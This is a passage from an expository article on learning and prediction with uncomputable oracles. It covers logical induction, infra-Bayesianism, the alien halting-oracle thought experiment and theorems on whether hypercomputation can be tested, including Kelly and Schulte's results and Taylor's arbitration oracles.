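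Such a function can serve as a time limit. The learner discards a program if it takes more than g(n) + c steps at position n, where c is an allowance that the learner also varies. Any correct program meets the limit at every position for a large enough c, because its running time is a computable function. A program that hangs exceeds the limit whatever the value of c, so the learner can discard it without knowing which programs halt. Adleman and Blum prove that identifying every computable sequence is strictly easier than solving the halting problem.

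Some uncomputable oracles do not help a learner. *When Oracles Do Not Help* (Slaman and Solovay, 1991) proved that these are the *1-generic* oracles that a halting oracle can compute. Roughly, a sequence is 1-generic if it eventually shows every pattern that a program can search for, except those that its opening already rules out. No Turing machine can print such a sequence, but a device that did so would not enable a learner to identify any class of computable sequences that the learner could not identify alone.

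A learner with a halting oracle still has limits, because Putnam's construction can be used to produce a sequence that is computable with the oracle but that the learner fails to predict. The learner also needs a reason to trust that the oracle is genuine, which no finite number of checks can prove.

### The agent and the box as one agent

Gold's learner is an ordinary program that consults a box, but one could also regard the program and the box as a single uncomputable learner. Dai (2009) proposed this view of a Bayesian agent in the online discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Dai accepted that a computable person could outdo Solomonoff's predictor by only a limited amount of log loss. But a person who could "start thinking uncomputable thoughts" might have an uncomputable prior and do better. A Bayesian agent is not supposed to change its prior, so Dai suggested that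 it might instead build a hypercomputer, and that the two together would behave like an agent with an uncomputable prior.

Even with the same machine and box, whether the extended agent outdoes the universal predictor depends on whether the predictor sees the box's answers. As with the scientist who consults an oracle, the regret bound covers the agent if those answers are part of the shared data, but not if the agent consults the box in private.

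Extending the agent does not explain how the original agent comes to trust the box. Before the two can act as one, the original agent must use its old prior to decide to build the box and rely on its answers. Abram Demski, who took part in the discussion, wanted a prior that would let an agent explicitly recognize a halting oracle in its environment, given enough evidence.

Dai also argued that an agent without a box can use probabilities that it cannot calculate. Let BB(n) be the *busy beaver* number, the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states takes on a blank tape. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Dai imagined a sequence of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, and a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100).

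Someone who knows how the sequence is defined can prove that always betting on 1 is best after the first few rounds, since no program can find the zeros. An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior keeps betting on 0 at positions with short descriptions, such as when a run of ones is exactly twice as long as the previous run. It does this infinitely often, so its total shortfall grows without limit. The regret bound still holds because it limits log loss, not money lost on bets. In practice, though, the loss is negligible, since it takes about 10³⁰ such mistakes to lose one unit.

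An agent that reasons this way needs a rule for when it can't prove which action is better. Dai noted that such a rule would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, but did not have one.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues offer a partial theory of this kind. They describe a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises them each day, while a slow process proves one theorem after another. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A procedure is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

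Many results follow from this condition. Suppose a fast program lists programs that all halt, though some take an enormous time. On day n, the inductor's probability that the nth program halts tends to 1. If this probability were below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for a proof that the program halts, and make at least ten cents per share. The inductor can therefore assign high probabilities to halting long before anyone could run the programs to the end. If the listed programs provably run forever, the inductor's probability that the nth program halts tends to 0 in the same way.

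The results are weaker for programs that run forever but cannot be proved to do so. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that, for any computable function f, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth such program halting within f(n) steps tends to 0. However, the probability that any one of these programs ever halts does not tend to 0 as the inductor keeps running, so the inductor does not solve the halting problem. The axioms do not rule out that the program halts, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of any sentence the axioms do not refute is above zero.

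A related theorem applies to the hypothesis that a box is a halting oracle. Let the new symbol b<sub>k</sub> stand for the box's answer about program k. A program can list the sentences "b<sub>k</sub> is true if and only if program k halts" for all k, and these sentences are jointly consistent with arithmetic. For any such list, the inductor's limiting probability that the first n sentences are all true stays above some positive constant as n grows. The inductor thus gives the hypothesis a positive probability, even though it involves an uncomputable function. The theorem does not guarantee a positive probability for the complete table of true answers, because the axioms do not settle whether some programs halt.

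Solomonoff's M assigns probability zero to the set of all consistent ways to answer every question of arithmetic, while the inductor's limiting probabilities assign that set a positive probability.

It is less clear how an inductor would learn from such a box. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor that conditions on a growing list of new facts is still an inductor, but they assume that a program can write out the list in polynomial time. No program can write out a halting oracle's answers, so the theorem does not cover them.

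Putnam's argument still applies because the inductor's probabilities on any given day are computable, so one can compute a sequence that defies them. The inductor can fail on this sequence without violating its own criterion, since generating the sequence requires running the inductor, which takes more time than the traders are allowed. The guarantees also concern only the long run, so an inductor altered to set every price to zero on day 23 would still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and note that it does not make decisions.

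### Incomplete hypotheses

An agent may not need a probability for everything its world does. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to leave questions open. Such a hypothesis is a convex set C of probability distributions (one closed under mixing). The agent assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the set but doesn't assign probabilities to its members. It judges a policy π by its expected reward in the worst case:

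$$V_C(\pi) = \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbf{E}_\mu^{\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

For the source that prints each digit of Omega twice, the hypothesis "every second bit repeats the one before" corresponds to the set of all distributions for which this is true. Most of these distributions are uncomputable, including the one that puts all its probability on the actual sequence, but the set has a very short description. If the agent may bet on each bit, it wins 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong. In the worst case, a bet on an original digit loses, so the agent bets only on the copies and is sure to win 1 on every pair of bits, without any model of Omega. The upper and lower limits in Kusum's theorem about reflective predictors are incomplete hypotheses of the same kind.

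The same idea applies to the room with the halting oracle. "Repeating the box's answer earns 1 every day" is an incomplete hypothesis because it does not specify the answers. Under it, using the box earns 1 per day even in the worst case, while declining to answer earns 0.1. An agent could therefore have good reason to use the box even if it cannot predict the answers. It would still need to give this hypothesis enough weight, because a strong belief that the box is dangerous could stop it from ever trying the box, as a dogmatic prior does with AIXI.

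Guarantees for computable learners are modest. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies agents that choose repeatedly among actions and must learn which set of distributions is correct. It measures their regret against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, which is easier to match than the best result in hindsight. On the doubled digits of Omega, an agent that knew only the rule about copies could meet this standard and still earn only half as much as one that knew Omega.

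*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first working implementation. The agent keeps several incomplete hypotheses, updates them on what it observes, and picks the action with the best worst-case value. In a test environment with uncertainty that had no known probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard reinforcement learning agents. The implementation handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which actions do not change the agent's later situation, so it does not cover an agent whose first visit to the box might have lasting consequences.

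## Thought experiments: the alien box that solves the halting problem

An agent can have good reason to use a box without believing that it is a halting oracle. Logicians and computer scientists have asked whether the agent could also rationally come to believe that it is one, mostly through a story about aliens. Martin Davis, who much later dismissed hypercomputation as a myth, asked in the 1958 textbook *Computability and Unsolvability* how anyone could rule out that aliens might one day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function.

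Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, used a thought experiment to object to the universal prior. Aliens contact Earth and say that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell sealed boxes, which they describe as halting oracles that answer one question an hour, and provide a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no fault. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud blocks the sale. It reasons with the universal prior, which gives halting oracles zero probability, so it concludes that the sample answered every question correctly by chance.

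People would not reason this way, so Dai concluded that the universal prior does not fully capture what we mean by learning from experience. Basing the prior on stronger machines does not solve the problem, because the aliens could then offer an even stronger box.

### Zero probability and pure chance

The AI is right in one sense that the probability is zero. The theorem on coin-tossing machines implies that a random program has probability zero of printing an endless list of correct halting answers covering every program, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

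The AI need not attribute the box's record to luck. Moshe Looks, in a reply that another participant forwarded to the discussion, pointed out that the halting problem is unsolvable only if programs may have any length. For programs of up to S bits, a finite table contains all the answers, and some program prints that table. At one question an hour, it would take about 60 years to ask about every program of up to 18 bits. By the regret bound, M would lose only about 27 bits plus a constant on those 524,287 answers, so it would usually assign a high probability to the box's next answer.

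Dai replied that the AI's probability for such a table is about 2^(−S), the same as for guessing the first S digits of Omega. This probability falls to zero as S grows, whereas a person's probability that the box is right would level off at some positive number. Even if the box had been right about every program of up to S bits, the AI would give it only about a 2^(−100) chance of being right about every program of up to S + 100 bits.

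An agent can assign such low probabilities and still predict well. For example, after a million heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 99.9999% that the next flip will be heads, about 50% that the next million flips will all be heads, and zero that every future flip will be heads.

### Reasoners inside the mixture

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2009 discussion with Dai that the universal prior does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to predict as well as any computable way of reasoning, including computable reasoning about uncomputable things.

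A person who trusts the box can't calculate its answers, but she expects every answer she manages to check to be right. This expectation is a computable rule that predicts agreement with the box whenever a check finishes. By the theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on selected bits, if the checks go on forever and always agree, the normalised predictor's probability for each further agreement approaches 1, however uncomputable the box's answers are.

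Dai at first accepted Yudkowsky's argument for people who are computable, but later found two ways such a person might still do better than M. In the first, the score is the number of correct guesses. An opponent with a hypercomputer works out which bit has the higher probability under M and always produces the other one. A player who guesses the more probable bit is then wrong every time, while a player who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often.

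Yudkowsky answered that M's probabilities would approach one half, so its log loss would stay within a constant of a coin-tosser's. If the fair coin has a weight of 2^(−20) in the mixture, the amounts by which M's probability for the likelier bit exceeds one half add up to at most about 7 over all time. A player who must name a single bit can toss a coin whenever M's probabilities are close to one half, and would then be right about half the time, provided the opponent can't predict the tosses.

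Dai's other point was that people can reason with probabilities they cannot calculate. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays BB(101) with probability 1/BB(100), where BB(n) is the busy beaver number. A person can see that the ticket is worth buying without knowing either number. But for any single number, the person's advantage over the mixture is limited. A program can run the record-holding machine with 100 states and count its steps, and the instructions for that machine take only about 1,700 bits, so the mixture contains the right probability too. The advantage grows without limit only over an endless series of such numbers, as in Dai's betting game with busy beavers.

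Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds for predictions about the box, but it doesn't resolve the objection about belief. A program that reproduces the trusting person's forecasts gains weight in the mixture because the forecasts come true, and it would gain just as much if she were right about every check for the wrong reason. Its weight measures how accurate her forecasts are, and the mixture has no way to convert that into a probability that the box is an oracle.

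### Whose computation matters

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, thinks that what matters is whether the reasoner's own mind can hypercompute, rather than whether the world can. In Kosoy's view, the mind probably can't. A mind that can't hypercompute can choose only among computable models, so it can't hope to do better than a method that matches the best of them. If part of the mind did hypercompute, one could count that part as belonging to the environment.

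A critic objected that nothing guarantees that any computable model will succeed, and that metaphysics is about what the world contains. Kosoy conceded the first point and would add incomplete models to the prior, including one that makes no predictions. Kosoy responded to the second point by doubting that it means much to ask what reality "really is".

This is a good argument about how to choose a method, but it doesn't support choosing M, because such a mind cannot compute M. It is also of little use to someone who cares about facts that nobody will ever observe.

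### What else the box could be

Testers can check the box's answer only if the program halts soon enough for them to see it or they can prove that it never halts. The aliens could have worked out those answers without an oracle, so a person who believes the box is an oracle has to explain why she prefers that belief to others that fit the same tests.

In 2004, logicians on a mailing list debated a sealed "crystal ball", imagined by Harvey Friedman, that decides halting for Turing machines with up to about 100 instructions. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, thought that a machine of that size could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and asked whether anyone would accept the ball's answer "doesn't halt" as a proof. Friedman (2004), replying under the same title, claimed that after suitable tests, such an answer would be more convincing than anything we know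 in science and engineering outside mathematics.

Timothy Chow (2004) then added a second group of aliens, who warn that the first group are charlatans who have monitored human mathematics and stored the answers we can verify. The second group recommends its own product, an ordinary computer 10¹⁰⁰ times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between trusting one group and the other.

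Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, proposed choosing the test programs at random, so that nobody could have prepared the answers. One could also ask the second group for a program on which the crystal ball fails. They should be able to supply one if the ball is a fraud.

Random tests would expose a stored list of answers, but they might not expose a box that runs each program for a very long time and then reports "runs forever" if it hasn't stopped. To catch this fake, testers need to guess its time limit. If the limit is 10¹⁰⁰ steps, they can submit a program that counts past 10¹⁰⁰ and stops. They know without running the program that it halts, but the box will report that it runs forever.

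A better fake would search for a proof, up to some enormous length, that the program halts. Testers who guessed that length could write a program that runs the same search on itself, loops forever if it finds a proof that it halts, and stops otherwise. As long as the proof system is reliable, the search fails and the program stops. The fake finds no proof either, so it wrongly classifies this program as one that never halts, and it is exposed too. Testers can expose any fake they can specify exactly, but for any finite series of tests there is a fake that passes.

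Hal Finney (2005), in a reply to Dai, suggested a less exotic way to fake the box. The aliens may have found a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. With it, the box could produce every answer that testers could check quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but Finney found it much easier to imagine than a real oracle. Dai proposed that testers start from a known solution and build the problem around it. For example, they could draw a map of cities around a route already known to be the shortest, then ask the box to find that route. Finney worried that problems made this way might be easier than typical ones.

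Chow accepted that clever methods could extend the tests a long way. If the question is whether a program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, a weak computer can catch an impostor with high probability and very little computation. Chow doubted that any finite certificate could do the same for a program that never halts. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) suggests that this doubt was too strong if testers may question several devices. It proves that a checker with modest computing power can confirm that a program never halts by questioning devices that share a certain kind of quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. This method would confirm answers one program at a time, and a single sealed box doesn't meet its conditions.

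Finney also gave a general reason to prefer the fakes. They require extremely large numbers but no infinities, so anyone who doubts that aliens could manage the large numbers should be infinitely more sceptical that they could manage an infinity. The universal prior does not support this argument, because it assigns lower probability to longer programs regardless of how long they run. An accelerated Turing machine is also much easier to describe than a large table of answers.

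### Ruling out the fakes

Dai replied that each fake the testers rule out should make a real oracle more credible. If the laws of physics allow oracles, then at some point building one would be easier than building a fake that passes all the tests.

Suppose a person initially gives a real oracle a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that the fakes able to handle every program of up to S bits have a total probability of 2^(−S). If the box turns out to be right about all those programs, her probability for the oracle becomes

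$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+2^{-S}}$$

Her probability is then about 51% for S = 20 and 99.9% for S = 30. If it had started at zero, as it does for Dai's AI, it would still be zero.

The calculation assumes that every fake eventually fails some test. But a fake whose limits lie beyond any test that people will ever complete passes them all, just as an oracle does, so tests cannot change the relative probability of the two. If the person ends up nearly certain that the box is an oracle, that is partly because she considered an oracle more plausible than such a fake from the start. She may have good reasons for this, but they must come from something other than the box's record, such as a physical theory that explains how the box works.

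The universal prior M can reproduce most of Dai's reasoning. It gives a positive probability to the hypothesis that the box will agree with every check that anyone completes, and this hypothesis becomes more probable relative to any rival that predicts an error that doesn't occur. But M cannot learn that the box is also right about the programs that nobody can check.

### A page of Omega's digits

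In another version of the story, the aliens hand over a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of Omega. Mathematicians quickly verify the first few, and later generations verify more, ever more slowly. Omega's digits look like coin tosses under the universal prior, so it might seem that a predictor using this prior would give the next digit a 50% chance of being correct however many had already been verified, while people would grow increasingly confident.

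The 50% is roughly the probability M gives to each value of the 31st digit before anyone has read it on the page. A person who trusts the aliens completely would give the same probability, because she doesn't know Omega's digits either. Once people have read the page, its digits are part of the data, and the question becomes whether the mathematicians' result for the 31st digit will match the printed one. "The results match the page" is a short rule. Suppose it starts with 2^(−20) times the weight of "the results are coin tosses". After 30 matches, it has about 1,000 times the weight of the coin-toss hypothesis, and if we consider only these two hypotheses, the probability of another match is more than 99.9%.

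Dai's figure of 2^(−100) has the same explanation. It is roughly the probability that M assigns to one particular list of answers, the correct one. A person who trusts the box is confident that its answers will be correct, but she doesn't know which list is correct. If her predictions are computable, dominance implies that the probability she assigns to the correct list is at most a constant times the probability M assigns to it. M's low probability for that list therefore doesn't show that M assigns a low probability to the box being right.

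M still differs from the person. Chaitin proved that any one consistent system of axioms can settle only finitely many digits of Omega, so mathematicians may never determine the 900th. That digit is still either right or wrong, and a person who believes it is right may have a true belief. M assigns no probability, not even 50%, to the claim that the digit is right, because the claim is not about any future observation. A logical inductor would assign it a probability, because the claim can be written as a sentence of arithmetic.

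The testers can detect an error in the printed value of Omega by waiting only if the value is too small. In that case, the rising total that approximates Omega from below eventually exceeds the range allowed by the printed thousand digits. If the value is too large, the total never reaches it, and the testers wait forever without learning why.

### What to pay for the box

For many buyers the difference would not affect the price. Someone who wants proofs or short routes can check whether the box finds them. As Finney remarked, a box that solves every problem we give it is probably worth the money even if it isn't a true oracle. An agent that predicts with M would expect the box to keep working and could pay as much as one that believes it is an oracle, unless a dogmatic prior stopped it from trying the box. Dai's later list of puzzles, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asks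 whether this is good enough in general. An AI that approximated Solomonoff's method might do as well as any other agent we could build, even if we would not consider its beliefs correct.

The box's answers can be valuable to a buyer who cares about things that nobody will observe. Suppose engineers are about to send a sealed habitat beyond all further contact, and everyone aboard will die if its control program ever halts. The box reports that program A eventually halts and program B never does, and no one can check either answer. Engineers who are 90% sure that the box is genuine should choose B and be willing to pay a great deal for the advice. The advice is worth nothing to AIXI, whose rewards are part of its observations, because it will observe the same things whichever program is aboard. An agent that did care about the passengers but could reason only with M would lack the probability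 it needed, which is the probability that B really runs forever.

The aliens might also sell two models: a cheaper one that runs each program for longer than any human check could last, and a true oracle that costs twice as much. No human check could show that the oracle is more accurate, so a buyer who cares only about checkable results has no reason to pay extra for it. The engineers still have a reason, because program B might halt after the cheaper model stops running it.

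## Theorems on whether hypercomputation can be tested

The debates about the alien box concerned particular tests and fakes, but logicians have also proved theorems about every test a computer could carry out, however much time it had. The results depend on how strong the hypothesis is, what the tester can observe at each step, and whether the tester needs a final verdict or only verdicts that eventually stop changing.

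### Four standards of success

Suppose a tester receives observations one at a time, forever, and after each one may call a fixed hypothesis true or false or give no verdict. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, compare several standards that a test method could meet:

- It *refutes* the hypothesis *with certainty* if it gives a final verdict of "false" after finitely many observations when the hypothesis is false, and never does so when it is true. This is roughly what Karl Popper meant by falsifiability.
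- It *verifies* the hypothesis *with certainty* if it gives a final verdict of "true" after finitely many observations exactly when the hypothesis is true.
- It *refutes* the hypothesis *in the limit* if its verdicts settle on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, they may go back and forth forever.
- It *verifies* the hypothesis *in the limit* if its verdicts settle on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true.

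A method *decides* a hypothesis if it both refutes and verifies it. In the limit, the tester need not know when the verdict has changed for the last time. All these standards require success on every possible sequence of observations. Otherwise a method that always answered "true" would succeed whenever the hypothesis was true.

E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam showed in 1965 that these standards match the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. A computable method can refute a hypothesis with certainty exactly when the hypothesis is Π₁, meaning that it has the form "for all" followed by a condition that a program can check from finitely many observations. Verification with certainty corresponds to Σ₁, refutation in the limit to Π₂, and verification in the limit to Σ₂.

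### A box that answers yes or no

Suppose a box reports on day k whether program k halts, and the hypothesis is that all its reports are correct. If the box reports "runs forever" for a program that halts, the tester can expose the error by running the program until it stops. If the box reports "halts" for a program that runs forever, running the program never proves the box wrong, however long the tester waits.

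A computable method can still refute the hypothesis in the limit:

1. Run all the programs in parallel as the reports come in. If a program stops after the box reported that it runs forever, answer "false" from then on.
2. Otherwise, take the first "halts" report that the runs have not yet confirmed, and answer "false" until that program stops.
3. When it stops, answer "true" once and return to step 2 for the next "halts" report.

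If the box is genuine, every wait ends, so the method outputs "true" infinitely often. If the box is wrong about some program, the method either detects the error in step 1 or waits forever in step 2, and in both cases it eventually outputs only "false".

This is a weak kind of success. With a genuine box, the tester outputs "false" most of the time, and no computable function of k bounds the wait for program k. A better method would eventually settle on "true" for every genuine box and for no fake, but no computable method can do this.

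A complete hypothesis specifies every future observation. Kelly and Schulte prove that if only finitely many observations are possible at each step, and a computable method verifies a complete hypothesis in the limit, then a program can compute everything the hypothesis predicts.

For yes-or-no observations the proof runs as follows. Let s be the one sequence for which the hypothesis is true. On s, the method answers "true" at every step after some step N. On any other sequence, it must keep returning to some other verdict. To compute the bit of s at position x, a program can do this:

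1. List all strings of m bits, starting with an m larger than both N and x.
2. Run the method on each string, and discard the string if any verdict after step N is not "true".
3. If all the remaining strings have the same bit at position x, output that bit. Otherwise, increase m by one and start again.

The beginning of s always survives, so any bit that the program outputs is correct. If the program never stopped for some x, strings of every length with the wrong bit at position x would survive. These strings would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, which must contain an infinite path by König's lemma. That path would be an infinite sequence with the wrong bit at x on which the method answers "true" at every step after N, so the method would have verified a false hypothesis. The program contains N as a constant, and the proof holds even if no one knows how to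 find N.

The answers to the halting problem are uncomputable, so no computable method can verify in the limit that a box gives those answers. No computable method can refute this hypothesis with certainty either, because one could turn such a method into a verifier in the limit by answering "true" until the method refuted the hypothesis.

Leshem (2018), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, uses König's lemma to prove the closely related result that no computable procedure decides in the limit whether a box prints a given uncomputable sequence. Leshem concludes that anyone who rejects the physical Church-Turing thesis must revise Popper's account of how experiments refute theories. This conclusion is too strong for a halting oracle, since a tester's verdicts can still settle on "false" for every fake oracle.

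Leshem also proves a positive result about repeated noisy measurements with an unknown average. A computable procedure can decide in the limit, with probability one, whether the average is a whole number k for which program k halts. The procedure estimates the average ever more precisely. As long as the estimates point to a whole number k, it runs program k, answering "false" until the program halts and "true" afterward. The hypothesis involves an uncomputable set, but its truth depends on only one fact about that set, whereas a claim about a halting oracle covers infinitely many programs.

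### How uncomputable a testable theory can be

Kelly and Schulte worked out how hard it can be to derive a hypothesis's predictions when a computable method can test the hypothesis. The table gives the highest level of difficulty for each kind of test. "No limit" means the predictions can lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

| What a computable method can do | Complete hypothesis, finitely many possible observations per step | Complete hypothesis, infinitely many | Any hypothesis, finitely many | Any hypothesis, infinitely many |
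|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide with certainty | impossible | impossible | computable | Π₁ |
| Verify with certainty | impossible | impossible | Π₁ | Π₁ |
| Refute with certainty | computable | no limit | Σ₁ | no limit |
| Decide in the limit | computable | no limit | Π₂ | no limit |
| Verify in the limit | computable | no limit | Π₂ | no limit |
| Refute in the limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

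The four impossible cases follow from an old argument for scepticism, which Kelly and Schulte credit to Sextus Empiricus. Whatever the tester has seen so far, the next observation could contradict a complete hypothesis, so no finite amount of data can verify it with certainty.

The entries for complete hypotheses with infinitely many possible observations are the most surprising, because a tester can sometimes refute such a hypothesis with certainty without being able to derive its predictions and compare them with the data. Kelly and Schulte construct a complete hypothesis that a computable method refutes with certainty, although its predictions lie beyond the whole arithmetical hierarchy. Their construction builds on a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

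A simplified version uses a box that goes through all the sentences of arithmetic and marks each one true or false. Whenever it marks a sentence of the form "there is a number k with property A" as true, it also prints the smallest such k. The tester checks the marks against each other:

- If a sentence contains no variables, such as 7 × 8 = 56, its mark must agree with the tester's own calculation.
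- "Not A" must have the opposite mark from A, and "A and B" must be true exactly if both parts are.
- If the box marks "there is a k with property A" as true and prints 12, it must mark A(12) as true and A(0) to A(11) as false.
- If it marks that sentence as false, it must mark A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all as false.

The box treats "every k has property A" as "there is no k without property A", so these rules cover all sentences. Any violation shows up after finitely many marks. If there are no violations, every mark is correct, because calculation confirms the marks on the simplest sentences and the mark on each more complex sentence is correct if the marks on simpler ones are. A computable method can therefore refute with certainty the hypothesis that the box is always right. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences, so the marks of a box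 that is always right lie above every level of the hierarchy.

The test depends on the printed number, which tells the tester exactly which later mark to check. Without it, a tester who saw "there is a k with property A" marked true would have to wait for the box to mark some A(k) as true. That wait might never end, so the hypothesis would be refutable only in the limit, as in the last row of the table. There is no upper limit on the numbers the box may print, so the test needs infinitely many possible observations.

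### Which Bayesians cannot match the computable method

The tester of this box sometimes notices an error long after it occurs. If the box wrongly marks "there is a k with property A" as false, that mark already contradicts the hypothesis, which fixes every mark. But the tester learns of the error only from later marks. A Bayesian agent must abandon the hypothesis as soon as the wrong mark appears, because a hypothesis has probability zero given data that contradict it.

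Kelly and Schulte conclude that no Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can match the computable method on their hypothesis. To match it, the agent's probability for the hypothesis would have to approach 1 on the sequence the hypothesis predicts and 0 on every other sequence. Such an agent would assign the hypothesis zero probability on any data that contradicted it, and would repeatedly assign it positive probability along the predicted sequence. One could then define the predicted observation at time n as the one that appears at position n in every longer string of data that leaves the hypothesis with positive probability. This definition would place the predictions in the arithmetical hierarchy, but they lie outside it.

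The agents that fail include every computable Bayesian and every Bayesian computable with a halting oracle or an oracle for any higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. For a second, incomplete hypothesis, Kelly and Schulte extend the result to all hyperarithmetical Bayesians. The theorems do not cover agents whose probabilities are even harder to compute.

The theorems also use a strict standard, under which an agent succeeds only if it reaches the right answer on every sequence. Kelly and Schulte point out that each Bayesian reaches the right answer with probability one according to its own prior, and they leave the reader to decide whether their standard is too strict or the Bayesian one too lenient. The Bayesian standard does not help an agent that faces a genuine box of this kind. A Bayesian with arithmetically definable probabilities must give the box's true output a prior probability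 of zero, so it can fail on that output and still count as successful by its own prior.

### Taylor's boxes and Kosoy's objection

In 2020 Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, asked whether claims of hypercomputation are falsifiable. Taylor proposed a box that, whenever it reports that a program halts, also gives a number of steps within which the program will stop. A tester can then expose either kind of error by running the program. It will eventually stop if the box was wrong to report "runs forever", and it will still be running after 5,000 steps if the box was wrong to report "halts within 5,000 steps".

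Taylor extended this to every level of the arithmetical hierarchy by having the tester and the box play a game. For example, the box might be asked whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs. If it answers yes, it must give an input n beyond which the program never halts, and the tester looks for a counterexample. If it answers no, the tester picks any n, and the box must give a larger input on which the program halts and a number of steps within which it does so. Whenever the box's answer is wrong, some series of moves by the tester exposes the error.

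Vanessa Kosoy objected that a real agent can observe only finitely many bits at a time. The box would have to print its number one digit at a time, and the tester would not know how many digits were coming. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever. A fake box could still report that the program halts, then print digits of the supposed number of steps forever. The axioms do not rule out the box's report, because they have *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In some of these models, the search succeeds after such a number of steps.

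Kosoy added a general theorem that if a computable procedure can test a complete hypothesis asymptotically, the hypothesis describes a computable environment. Kelly and Schulte had proved this for finitely many possible observations. Taylor accepted the objection and added a note to the original argument. Both results are correct, but Taylor's assumes that the box can return any whole number in a single observation. Kosoy's assumption fits physical agents better because, as Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) note in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, all our perceptions derive from discrete events such as the clicks of a detector.

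### Arbitration oracles

Taylor then looked for a form of hypercomputation that a tester could refute from yes-or-no answers alone, and arrived at the arbitration oracle. This oracle gives a program's output (0 or 1) if the program halts and an arbitrary 0 or 1 if it doesn't. The tester can expose any error by running the program until it halts.

No program can implement an arbitration oracle. If one could, a second program could run the first on the second's own source code and output the opposite bit. The second program would always halt, so the first would have to match its output, which is impossible.

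The hypothesis "this box is an arbitration oracle" is incomplete because it does not specify the box's answers about programs that run forever, so the theorem about complete hypotheses does not apply. A tester who answers "true" until the first error appears decides this hypothesis in the limit. A computable agent can thus correctly settle on the view that a box hypercomputes, though it never becomes certain and does not learn which of the many possible functions the box computes. Kosoy had accepted that something like this was possible, but observed that confirmation would be extremely slow and that fairly simple rival hypotheses would stay plausible for an uncomputably long time. Kosoy also argued that an agent does not need uncomputable hypotheses for this, because the test itself is a computable description of what the box must do.

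Arbitration oracles are also the strongest form of hypercomputation that a tester can refute with certainty from yes-or-no answers. Taylor argued this for a tester who reasons from Peano arithmetic, but a similar argument covers every computable test. If a computable test can refute a hypothesis with certainty, and at least one possible box satisfies the hypothesis, then a machine with any arbitration oracle can produce answers that also satisfy it.

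The machine chooses its answers one at a time. Call a string of answers *dead* if, by some later length, the method has rejected every continuation of it. A program can confirm that a string is dead by trying all the continuations. By König's lemma, every string that is not dead has an infinite continuation that the method never rejects. Before each answer, the machine writes a program that checks in parallel whether answering 0 or answering 1 would produce a dead string. If the program finds that one of them would, it outputs the other, and the arbitration oracle must choose that output. If neither would, the program runs forever, and both choices are safe. The string therefore never becomes dead, and the method never rejects the machine's answers.

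As a result, a tester who demands refutation with certainty cannot distinguish a halting oracle from every weaker box. If a halting oracle passes such a test, some machine with an arbitration oracle passes it too. Taylor argued that giving the tester its own arbitration oracle would not help. A commenter pointed out that the proof allows one hidden machine to produce both the box's answers and those of the tester's oracle. The discussion did not settle whether the conclusion still holds if the tester's oracle is independent of the box.

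### Consistent guessing

Scott Aaronson had described the same task earlier in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calling it the *consistent guessing problem*. He used it to give a short proof of a 1936 theorem by J. Barkley Rosser: a formal system cannot be both consistent and complete if it is strong enough to describe computer programs and a program can list its axioms. A system that was both would prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program outputs 1". A program could then solve the consistent guessing problem by searching for the proof or disproof, but no program can solve that problem.

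Aaronson then asked whether consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem. It is, and readers of the post traced the answer to work that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972. Their *low basis theorem* gives one proof. All possible lists of answers form a tree that branches in two at each question. A program can cut off each branch as soon as some program halts with an output that contradicts it, and the infinite paths that remain are exactly the arbitration oracles. The theorem states that every infinite tree of this kind has a *low* path, meaning that the halting problem for machines that use the path as an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. An oracle from which a machine could compute the halting answers is not low, because the halting problem for machines that use it is strictly harder than the ordinary one. A low arbitration oracle therefore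 cannot solve the halting problem.

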